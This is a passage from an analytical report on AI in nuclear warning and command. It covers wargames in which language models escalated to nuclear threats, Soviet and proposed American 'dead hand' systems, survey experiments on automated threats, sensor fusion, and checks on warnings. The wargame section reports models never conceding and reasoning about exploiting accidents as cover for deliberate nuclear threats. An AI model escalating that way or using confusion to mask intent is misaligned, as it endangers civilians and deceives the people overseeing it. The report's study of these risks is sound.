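| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step (an alert, a show of force or anything more severe), the other reduced its own level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time.

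### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Payne reports that at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear threats and shows of force, a milder step, in 95 per cent of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to this second result.

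The second number probably overstates how often models deliberately used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale puts a threat of strategic attack above the actual use of tactical weapons, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would pass the 450 mark without firing a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude's written reasoning included staying "below actual nuclear use" as a reason for making such a threat. The counts also include occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

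Comparing the 95 per cent with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the wargame is also misleading. A game counts towards the 95 per cent if either side reaches the threshold on any turn, whereas a human team wrote one plan for each scenario. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. A human team with a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 78 per cent chance of using them at least once in 16 turns, close to the models' average of 76 per cent. Real teams' decisions would not be independent from turn to turn, so this similarity does not show that people and models are equally aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues offer a better comparison because their experts and models faced the same crisis.

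The instructions may have encouraged escalation too. They described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Gemini repeatedly described its unpredictability as a tool, which may reflect its assigned character more than a tendency it would show as an adviser. The games rewarded territory and always ended with a winner, and no model had a population at risk. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. To explain the absence of concessions, he suggests that training may have made them hard for the models to choose, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may be that the rules gave them little reason to concede.

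### Deadlines, accidents and a strike nobody forecast

The most often repeated finding from Payne's study is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In six games with no stated time limit, it reached the tactical threshold once and lost every game against another model. In eight games that would end on a fixed turn, it reached the threshold every time and won six. Its median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A model that appears cautious in one test may therefore be aggressive in another. Payne accepts that the deadline was part of the scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

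A nuclear alert also imposes a deadline, but that deadline leaves a president less opportunity to think and check the evidence, whereas GPT-5.2 had the same opportunity to reason on every turn. Under its deadline, a losing model faced certain defeat if it held back. Its situation was thus more like that of a leader who fears losing missiles in their silos than that of one who has two minutes to read a radar report.

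Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, while the other saw a sudden escalation and had to guess the motive. This is more like detecting a real missile launch with an unclear purpose, such as the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, than like a faulty chip showing missiles that don't exist. The models often considered how to benefit from the confusion. After one accident, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless, and Claude reasoned that another accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

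This part of the design cannot show whether a model is good at recognising accidents. The opponent received no evidence that could distinguish an accident from a deliberate act, and accidents were unlikely on any single turn, so assuming hostile intent would usually have been correct. A better test would supply imperfect clues, such as an apology from the other side or a report of a computer fault, and measure whether the response changed with the strength of the clues.

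The models also underestimated some attacks. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that it did not fully carry out. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop at conventional weapons, but GPT-5.2 then chose a nuclear campaign. This resembles the cry-wolf effect in people, except that Gemini was judging a rival's behaviour rather than an alarm.

In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, in the form of a final warning, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne counts the forecast as a failure, although Gemini had judged its opponent's intentions fairly well and could not have predicted the accident. Similarly, a commander who correctly judges a rival's intentions still cannot rule out an unauthorised or accidental launch.

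OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these games, so the percentages describe three older models under one set of rules and are not estimates of what current systems would do. The dependence on framing is more likely to still apply, because Lamparth and colleagues also found it in an earlier generation of models.

### Which results concern a doubtful warning

The Nuclear Biscuit is the only one of these simulations that puts players in the position of a leader who has received a missile warning. It is good evidence that many people will launch under that pressure, but so far only weak evidence about how they weigh the chance of a false alarm. The survey on listing a "don't launch" option is relevant to the same decision, because the list of options affects the response however accurate the warning is.

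Schneider's wargame concerns choices that leaders make before a missile alert arrives. When leaders raise readiness or delegate authority in a crisis, they determine what a later false alarm could set off and how many people could stop it. The game's evidence on this is indirect, but it comes from many experienced players working in groups.

The language-model games are mainly evidence about escalation in general. In them, a model plays a national leader pursuing goals against a rival, whereas a warning system has to decide whether a signal is a missile. A model that plays a leader aggressively would not necessarily raise false alarms in a warning system. Its aggression would matter more if a government used a similar model to recommend responses, since the model might recommend escalation even after a correct assessment of the warning. Tao's small trial, in which two older models interpreted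 warning indicators, is closer to the problem of an ambiguous warning.

None of these studies compared how a human team and an automated system responded to the same false alarm. Such a comparison would also need scenarios in which the attack is real, because otherwise a system that never responded would get a perfect score.

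## Automatic retaliation and the case for it

The "dead hand" orders that one team planned in Schneider's wargame had a precedent in the Soviet Union, which built a system to retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

A nuclear-armed state might hope to escape retaliation by killing its enemy's leaders or cutting their communications before they can order a response. Strategists call this decapitation. The argument for automatic retaliation is that an attacker has much less to gain from a surprise attack if retaliation would follow anyway.

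The other half of the argument is that automatic retaliation could prevent some mistaken launches. If leaders think they will lose the chance to retaliate once the warheads land, even a doubtful alert puts them under great pressure to launch. But if they are confident that their forces will retaliate without them, they can wait to find out whether the alert is real.

Soviet leaders had reasons to want this reassurance. In a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that well-informed officials did not trust Soviet communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack and respond. He said the basic Soviet posture was therefore to strike first if an attack seemed imminent. Warning time was also shrinking. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet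 planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact, according to the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009).

### How Perimeter worked

Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped to build the Soviet system, called Perimeter. It came online in 1985 and worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, a high official switched the system on. Until then it lay mostly dormant.
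2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they detected one, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, since someone was presumably alive to give orders.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed directly to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
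5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the weapons that had survived.

Yarynich stressed that the bunker crew could launch but did not have to. When asked what he would have done in their place, he said he did not know. Thompson doubted that many officers would refuse, because they would be alone underground with a checklist and strong evidence that an enemy had destroyed their country. Perimeter thus kept a human in the loop, but the crew had few means of checking the sensors and no superior to consult.

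Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Surikov said he and his staff had designed one, in which the sensors would launch the command missiles. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a general's advice. General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), several others interviewed for the same project said the automatic trigger was in place, to be activated only in a crisis. The most likely explanation is that the military rejected the fully automatic trigger and adopted the version with a bunker crew. That fits what Surikov, Danilevich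 and Yarynich said, though all of these accounts rest on memory.

According to Yarynich and a former Soviet space official, Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar showed something ominous but unclear, they could switch Perimeter on and wait. This would help explain why Moscow kept the system secret, since it could calm Soviet leaders without the enemy knowing about it, while deterrence would have required disclosure. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it.

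Little is known about Perimeter today. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said it was functioning and had "even been improved", but did not explain how, in an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control (The Moscow Times, 2020), but that general instruction is weak evidence about Perimeter.

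Yesin also pointed out that by the time Perimeter acts, Russia could fire only the missiles that had survived the first attack. Because the system preserves the ability to order a launch without protecting the missiles themselves, leaders who mainly fear losing their missiles would still be under pressure to launch early.

### Explosions and warnings as triggers

Perimeter required explosions before it would retaliate, which made it much less vulnerable to false alarms than launch on warning. None of the nuclear false alarms between 1960 and 1995 involved an explosion, so a system that required one would not have responded to any of them. A false alarm might have led a Soviet leader to switch Perimeter on, but that leader could have switched it off again.

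An explosion trigger can still fail. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if an earthquake, a reactor meltdown, a power cut and a computer virus coincided. Most of these could happen together, because a large earthquake could cause the meltdown and the power cut as well as shake the seismic sensors. Yarynich replied that the bunker crew would still have to decide.

A real explosion is probably a greater danger. Suppose one warhead goes off by accident, or in a limited strike, while a cyberattack has cut the link to the General Staff. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion but could not show who caused it or whether more were coming. The crew might then start an all-out war.

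A system that retaliates on warning can launch its weapons before they are destroyed on the ground, but any false alarm from the sensors or their software could also trigger a launch.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American equivalent is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, and hard-to-detect cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to respond. They considered three other solutions: building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and placing missiles near adversaries to push them into negotiations. All three had drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth, in which the president would choose responses in advance and an AI system would detect the attack, select the matching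 response and direct American forces to carry it out.

Despite its name, the proposed system would differ from Perimeter, most importantly by acting on its own assessment of the incoming threat, without having to wait for an explosion or for the president to die. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that this would make it "far more than" a dead-man switch.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks in 2024, revised the plan. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, hoping to deter an attack. Several algorithms of different designs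 would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

The most persuasive part of the plan is having the president think through the decision in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president facing a real attack would be making the decision for the first time, in minutes. Preparing should help, but manual mode provides this benefit without automatic launch, as would ordinary exercises without AI. Weiner's survey experiment suggests that the choices prepared for the president should also include not launching.

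Agreement between algorithms offers limited protection, because the same faulty infrared data can mislead programs of different designs. Lowther and McGiffin say that new software should not replace the requirement for both satellites and radar to detect an attack. But a system that waits for radar cannot save much time on detection, because faster software does not bring the missiles within radar range any sooner. Automatic mode would save time mostly by removing the president's time to think.

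### Whether the new weapons require it

O'Brien (2019) gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?* and thought the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched by a large rocket, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens coasts but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but they have been one since the Cold War.

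AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes a different view of hypersonic gliders, arguing that they get much closer before sensors detect them, which leaves less than ten minutes for a decision. The disagreement may be partly about which sensor's detection counts as the warning. Infrared satellites should still see the rocket that launches a glider, while ground radars may pick up the low-flying glider late. In that case leaders would receive the first warning as early as before but would wait longer for confirmation. That delay is a serious problem for dual phenomenology, but it also makes an automatic response more dangerous, because only one kind of sensor would be reporting for more of the available time.

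O'Brien's other main objection was that the system would have to work with the worst data. An adversary has strong reasons to feed false information to sensors before a war and to destroy sensors and communications once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin had cited AI's success at the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. AI has improved enormously since 2019 and may cope better with missing data, but it still cannot recover information that no sensor has collected.

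In an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Michael Horowitz, who later ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, raised the problem of training software on simulated attacks. He also feared that people might trust the software so much that a future Petrov would not use his judgement, "or that there is no Petrov". Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not believe an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they did believe it without other evidence, and afterwards wrongly recalled that there had been some.

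There are also simpler ways to make retaliation certain. During the Cold War the United States kept aircraft in the air with crews who could order a launch if command centres on the ground were destroyed, and it told the Soviet Union about them. O'Brien suggested more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's plane, and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if their government no longer existed. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting a first strike, with many American deaths. But automation could save those lives only by deterring the attack.

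AI Frontiers argues that politicians, and authoritarian rulers above all, would never hand over a decision as important as nuclear retaliation. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Perimeter is only a partial counterexample, because it transferred authority when the leaders appeared to be dead, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would require a living president to give up the final decision.

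### Survey experiments on automated threats

An automated threat might be more believable because a computer does not fear the consequences of carrying it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, registering their predictions before collecting the data.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people control the weapons, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on.

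Members of the public read one version each. The sample of members of parliament (MPs) was small, so each MP read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
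| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to using force rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. Participants given the automated version were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left this out, which may be why the effect on support for force was less clear.

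The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance. Even if automation had no effect on any of the three answers, at least one of the three tests would show a difference this strong about 6 per cent of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

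In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and warn NATO countries against automating nuclear launch, citing the risks of malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in the machine. They also note that a government could falsely claim to have such a system, and that others would find the claim very hard to verify. The survey removed this doubt by telling respondents that the system was on.

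The scenario also tests a different use of automation from the one Lowther and McGiffin propose. Russia uses the threat to protect a conquest, not to deter a nuclear attack on itself. And its system would respond to a warning of conventional weapons, so a flock of birds mistaken for strike aircraft could start a nuclear war.

Fear of such an accident may help make the threat work. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state gains an advantage by creating a risk that neither side fully controls. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a higher perceived risk of accident could make the target more willing to back down. If so, making the system safer would make the threat less effective. An explosion-triggered system avoids this problem because it deters by making retaliation likely after a real attack.

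### When credibility could outweigh the risk of accident

If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would do similar harm, automating retaliation reduces the overall danger only when:

chance of attack removed by deterrence + chance of mistaken launch by leaders removed > chance of mistaken launch added by the system

A system that retaliates only after detecting nuclear explosions may discourage an attack, and past false alarms would not have triggered it. It also gives leaders a reason to wait, but only if they trust it, and no public record shows that a Soviet leader ever held back because of Perimeter.

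A warning trigger gains nothing from the middle term, because it does not wait either, so only deterrence can justify it. In the illustrative crisis week used earlier, the chance of attack was 5 per cent. A system with two sensors and some shared causes of error had about a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm that week, so automatic launch would break even if it deterred one attack in twelve. With a single sensor, the chance of a false alarm was 3.8 per cent, and automatic launch would have to deter three attacks in four to break even. In peacetime, false alarms outnumbered attacks so heavily that deterring every attack would not be enough for either system to break even.

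These figures make automation look somewhat worse than it is, since a president might launch on some of the same false alarms. They also show that switching to automatic only in a crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest, is much less reckless than leaving it on permanently. But preventing one attack in twelve may be difficult when an attacker already has to expect retaliation from American submarines. An adversary might also see the switch to automatic as preparation for war, which could make an attack more likely.

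Survey answers cannot provide the missing numbers. A 12-point rise in the British public's estimate of the likelihood of a Russian launch does not show how much less likely Russia or China would be to attack the United States. The answers about accidents are also opinions, and the public and MPs disagreed. The real accident rate would depend on sensors, software and procedures that neither group had seen.

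The case for automatic retaliation is strongest for a state with easily destroyed leaders and communications and few weapons that could survive an attack. Such a state may also have few satellites and radars to check a warning, so letting a warning alone trigger automatic retaliation would be especially dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which would reduce the temptation to automate for defensive reasons.

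## Checks on a warning before anyone acts

Forces that can survive a first strike give leaders time to check a warning, but that time helps only if the checks can find errors. The main American checks date from the Cold War, when errors usually came from faulty sensors and computers. Several of these checks work less well against software that gives plausible wrong answers.

### Conferences and confidence levels

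In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked missile warnings in up to three successive conference calls. They stayed on the first, a missile display conference, until NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat was still possible, a threat assessment conference followed, and steps to protect bombers and command aircraft began. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, no warning had ever reached the last stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

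A conference catches errors that affect one command post and not another. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because their screens disagreed. A conference catches far fewer errors when every post has the same wrong data. At the time, the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, but the older radars that would have detected land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. Officers at the Pentagon could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against satellite and radar data, but its account of a land-based missile attack only against satellite data.

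Secrecy can also exclude people from the discussion of a warning. In *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, DeGering (2016) reports that the United States excluded NORAD's Canadian staff from about half of the senior conferences on cyberattacks because they included information that only Americans were allowed to hear. If hackers had made NORAD's screens show a false attack, some of the people able to notice might have been missing from the conference.

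Officers must also report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. They first make this judgment using satellite data alone. The medium level lets them pass on a doubtful warning without presenting it as certain. However, "medium" could mean either that the evidence is mixed or that there is very little of it.

The American scale for cyberattacks separates these two situations. DeGering lists its four assessments as yes, no, concern and pending. "Concern" means an attack may be in progress and precautions may be justified, while "pending" means the commander does not yet have enough information to judge. Missile warning may use similar categories, since STRATCOM's 2011 instruction mentions earlier missile events "assessed as YES". A president who hears "pending" knows that the next radar report could change the assessment completely.

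### Two kinds of sensor in practice

Dual phenomenology catches errors that affect only one type of sensor, such as the false alarm in 1983 when sunlight misled Soviet satellites. Its protection depends on how much of the threat area both types of sensor cover. According to Hayes, STRATCOM rates a type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red below that. If infrared and radar each covered 75 per cent of an area and their gaps did not overlap, both would cover only half of it.

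The lack of a second detection is evidence of a false alarm only if the second sensor should have detected a real attack. An officer who does not know that a radar is out of service could dismiss a warning of a real attack. STRATCOM requires the units that warn forces overseas to report within moments any loss of capability that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes.

The same instruction makes "stereo" coverage the standard for overseas warning, meaning that two infrared satellites view an area from different angles. This locates a missile more precisely and can expose a reflection that reaches only one satellite. But both satellites detect heat, so the same natural heat source might register as a rocket on both.

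Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor could fail against some weapons. Global Zero (2020) expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast to escape detection for their entire flight, so a leader who followed this rule would receive no confirmation before the explosions. Leaders who adopt the rule accept that risk in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Changes after the alarms of 1979 and 1980

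NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed both their equipment and their procedures after the false alarms:

| Change | Error it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate $16 million facility for testing software | Simulated attacks reaching live screens | People mistaking an exercise for an attack |
| Software that traces each message and checks it for corruption | Numbers changing between analysis and transmission | An analysis that is wrong to begin with |
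| A display of outgoing warnings, an alarm when one is sent, and release by NORAD's commander | NORAD not knowing what other command posts see | A commander who believes a false warning |
| A new format for testing communication lines | A fault turning an empty attack message into a full one | Faults in real warning messages |
| SAC compares NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting bombers | Crews reacting to a single faulty feed | The unspecified conditions in which this step does not apply |

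Before the last change, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Afterward, a false message from NORAD would usually have to agree with the direct feeds before crews started their engines.

GAO expected these measures to prevent a repeat of the test-data and faulty-chip alarms, but warned in 1981 that sensors could still produce false launch reports because no design can cover every exception. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had not stopped. The National Security Archive cites Bruce Blair's account that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. The reforms may therefore have done more to stop forces from reacting to false reports than to stop the reports themselves, although this is hard to confirm without published counts.

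GAO also found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts processed data differently. These differences can confuse officers in a crisis, but they can also help officers who know which ones are normal, because identical programs would all make the same mistakes.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. Officials who blamed a chip or a tape could convince themselves that replacing it had made the system foolproof.

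Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who manage the response, because the two jobs involve different considerations at a moment of extreme pressure. They admitted that the question had received little or no formal study, but nobody they asked disagreed. A single AI product that both assesses threats and triggers responses, as the Pentagon's planned threat-synthesis engine might, would remove that separation.

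### China's faster alternative

China is building the ability to launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. It could require both its infrared satellites and its large warning radars to confirm an attack, but it probably does not, according to the Jamestown Foundation's April 2026 study.

The study's evidence comes mostly from Chinese military and technical writing. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese texts on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. A research director in China's missile force received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, but nearly all the remedies they propose are technical, such as comparing several successive radar scans or identifying what misleads infrared satellites. Several hope that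 AI will distinguish real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time.

One reason for this emphasis on speed is that China has long relied on a fairly small nuclear force, so it would lose a larger share of its ability to retaliate if missiles were destroyed on the ground. Better sensors and software might also reduce false alarms without adding delay. But a check that uses the same data and software as the warning is less likely to find errors in them.

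The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that secrecy rules out high confidence in its findings. Engineers naturally write about engineering, and China could have a strict rule for checking warnings that never appears in a journal. Some Chinese writers have also warned of the danger, including in a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. The foundation considers it unlikely that China has such a system. The evidence therefore supports concern about how China checks a warning more than it supports a claim that China would launch automatically.

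### How combining sensors can remove a check

Software can combine infrared and radar data in different ways. Separate programs can judge each sensor's data, with a warning counted as confirmed only if both report an attack. Alternatively, a single model can take in all the measurements and produce one score. Chinese researchers have worked on this second approach, a form of data fusion. It can reduce random errors, keep working if one sensor fails, and reach a result sooner.

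When a model combines evidence from two sensors, a strong signal from one can outweigh the lack of a signal from the other. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 100 before any signal arrives. The model multiplies those odds by 10,000 for a very clear infrared signal and divides them by ten for an empty radar screen. The odds become 10 to 1, and the display shows a 91 per cent chance of attack. Under a rule requiring both sensors to detect an attack, the same warning would be unconfirmed.

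If the model's figures are right, 91 per cent is the correct answer and the rule wastes information. But the figure of 10,000 comes from past examples, and an unfamiliar pattern of sunlight might produce the same signal without a missile. If the signal really makes an attack only ten times more likely, the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent. Dual phenomenology protects against this mistake because it requires confirmation from the second sensor, however much confidence there is in the first.

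A shared model can also introduce a shared fault, and in the earlier illustration such a fault greatly weakened the two-sensor check. The single score may hide the problem, because officers who cannot see what each sensor contributed cannot tell whether the two sensors agreed or one accounted for most of the score. According to the Jamestown Foundation, operators short of time may choose a high-confidence combined verdict over separate confirmation.

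Engineers can keep most of the benefit by having each sensor's program record its own verdict before the data are combined. The combined score would then be advisory, and the system would still need two separate verdicts. The study lists this kind of arrangement, including "dual algorithms" that each assess one type of sensor, among the signs that would indicate China had adopted a real safeguard, but it found few such signs.

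### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned residents that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. There was no missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and published its *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018).

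To make its missile drills realistic, the agency had been holding them without telling its warning officers in advance. That morning the night-shift supervisor began one by playing a recorded message over the phone. According to Connecticut Public (2018), the recording contained the words "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise" but also "This is not a drill", which departed from the standard script. Two supervisors had also misunderstood each other. An officer on the day shift believed the attack was real and sent the public alert.

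The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* notes that no second officer had to confirm the alert. Asking the same officer to confirm it would probably not have helped, because the officer meant to send it. STRATCOM uses a similarly limited check overseas. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which prevents accidental releases but not sincere mistakes. Hayes notes that a site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

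The agency realised its error very quickly but had no standard procedure for correcting it. According to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first authoritative correction took 13 minutes and appeared on social media. The correction through the alert system took 38 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile needs to reach its target. If a false military alert lasted as long, an adversary could see forces preparing and respond before the cancellation arrived.

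STRATCOM's overseas warning units have a set procedure for withdrawing a false report, so staff do not have to invent one during an emergency. They must immediately send a cancellation message and announce it on a conference call. If a fault keeps producing false reports, they can shut down their own transmissions. The instruction that sets out this procedure does not show how quickly it works in practice.

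NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* says the state's inquiry blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors. According to the Benton Institute's *Prepared Testimony of FCC Public Safety Chief*, Hawaii began requiring two people to approve tests and live alerts. It also worked with its software supplier on further safeguards. The FCC also recommended that more than one authorised person validate an alert. A second approver is most useful with a separate source of information, such as a direct line to the military, because someone who had heard only the same confusing recording might have approved the same mistake.

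### Checking AI-written intelligence

The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 got past several people partly because they could not easily see which claim a chatbot had inferred. A label on each important claim would help more than a general notice that AI helped write the report, which would do little because readers may soon see such notices on almost everything. Each label could link to the original intercept or document, show whether a person or a program drew the conclusion, and list anyone who had since read the original.

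A second analyst could then start with the claim on which an operation depends. For the ship, that was the purpose of the cargo, not its route or owner. The analyst would read the manifest and the intercepts and decide what they supported before looking at the chatbot's explanation. This might take minutes or hours, which is feasible before boarding a ship but much less so during a missile alert.

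Labels can also be wrong. A language model may cite a real document that does not support its claim, so someone has to read the source, not just confirm that it exists. Labels that record a claim's origin can also reveal that two apparently independent reports repeat the same chatbot answer. Agencies would still need a list of everyone who received a report, so that they could withdraw it as quickly as they sent it.

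### Confidence scores that people can use

A confidence score is calibrated if events happen as often as it suggests. For example, about 80 in 100 of the alerts that software rates 80 per cent likely to be real should be real. Scores that are calibrated in a laboratory may not be calibrated in a warning centre, because developers need many examples of attacks to train the software and so use far more than occur in real life.

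Suppose that half the training examples are attacks and that the software correctly gives one pattern among them a 99 per cent chance of being an attack. If only one signal in 2,000 is an attack when the system is in use, the same pattern has about a 5 per cent chance of being one. An officer who read 99 per cent on the screen would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack, even though the software had learned its examples perfectly.

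Engineers can correct the score, but to do so they need an estimate of how likely an attack is that day, and that likelihood changes in a crisis. It may be safer if the software reports only how strongly the sensor data point to an attack, and people add their judgement of the political situation separately. Otherwise the software might raise its score because of political tension, and commanders might then count the same tension again.

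### Separate teams, difficult tests and authority to stop

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that leaders always have independent sources to check AI against. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and ensuring that warning systems can still work without AI. Using different training data protects against one bad dataset, but not against a faulty sensor whose readings go to every algorithm.

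A separate team with direct access to sensor data could catch that error, as officers did in November 1979. The team would need to record its view before seeing the software's conclusion, and to practise often enough to keep its skills. This takes staff and time, and a team that normally agrees with the software may look like an unnecessary expense until the two disagree.

Tests need to include rare events and deliberate deception. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to measure how often AI invents information when given data like those it would handle in service, because public tests may not resemble secret military work. It also recommends simulated attacks on the software and its operators together. An operator may notice a deception that the software misses, or may ignore a suspicion because the software reports high confidence.

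To show with 95 per cent confidence that software mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 harmless events for an attack, testers would need about 3,000 varied trials in a row without an error. Even then, they would learn little about how well the software resists deception, because an adversary would look for a trick that works instead of choosing one at random.

Realistic tests can also cause false alarms. Simulated data caused the alarm of November 1979, and an unannounced drill caused the one in Hawaii. Testers should keep simulated attacks off live networks, even though officers may behave differently when they know that an attack on their screen cannot be real.

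Someone must also have clear authority to stop an action and a working way to do it. In the USS Gettysburg's carrier group, the officer with that responsibility ordered a halt almost five minutes after the first shot. Commanders can use exercises to measure how long it takes to issue a stop order and get it to the weapon. If that takes four minutes and the weapon fires after three, the order comes too late to prevent the shot.

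### Reviews by outsiders

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In earlier reviews, reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that all three assumptions may fail once AI influences intelligence, targeting and warning.

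The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* offers questions for such a review. How do officials know that they have tested a system thoroughly for its actual use? Can staff take over manually if it fails? Are there measurable signs that operators have begun to rely on it too much? What triggers an audit of an automated decision? These questions are useful, but a government could answer them all on paper without running any difficult tests.

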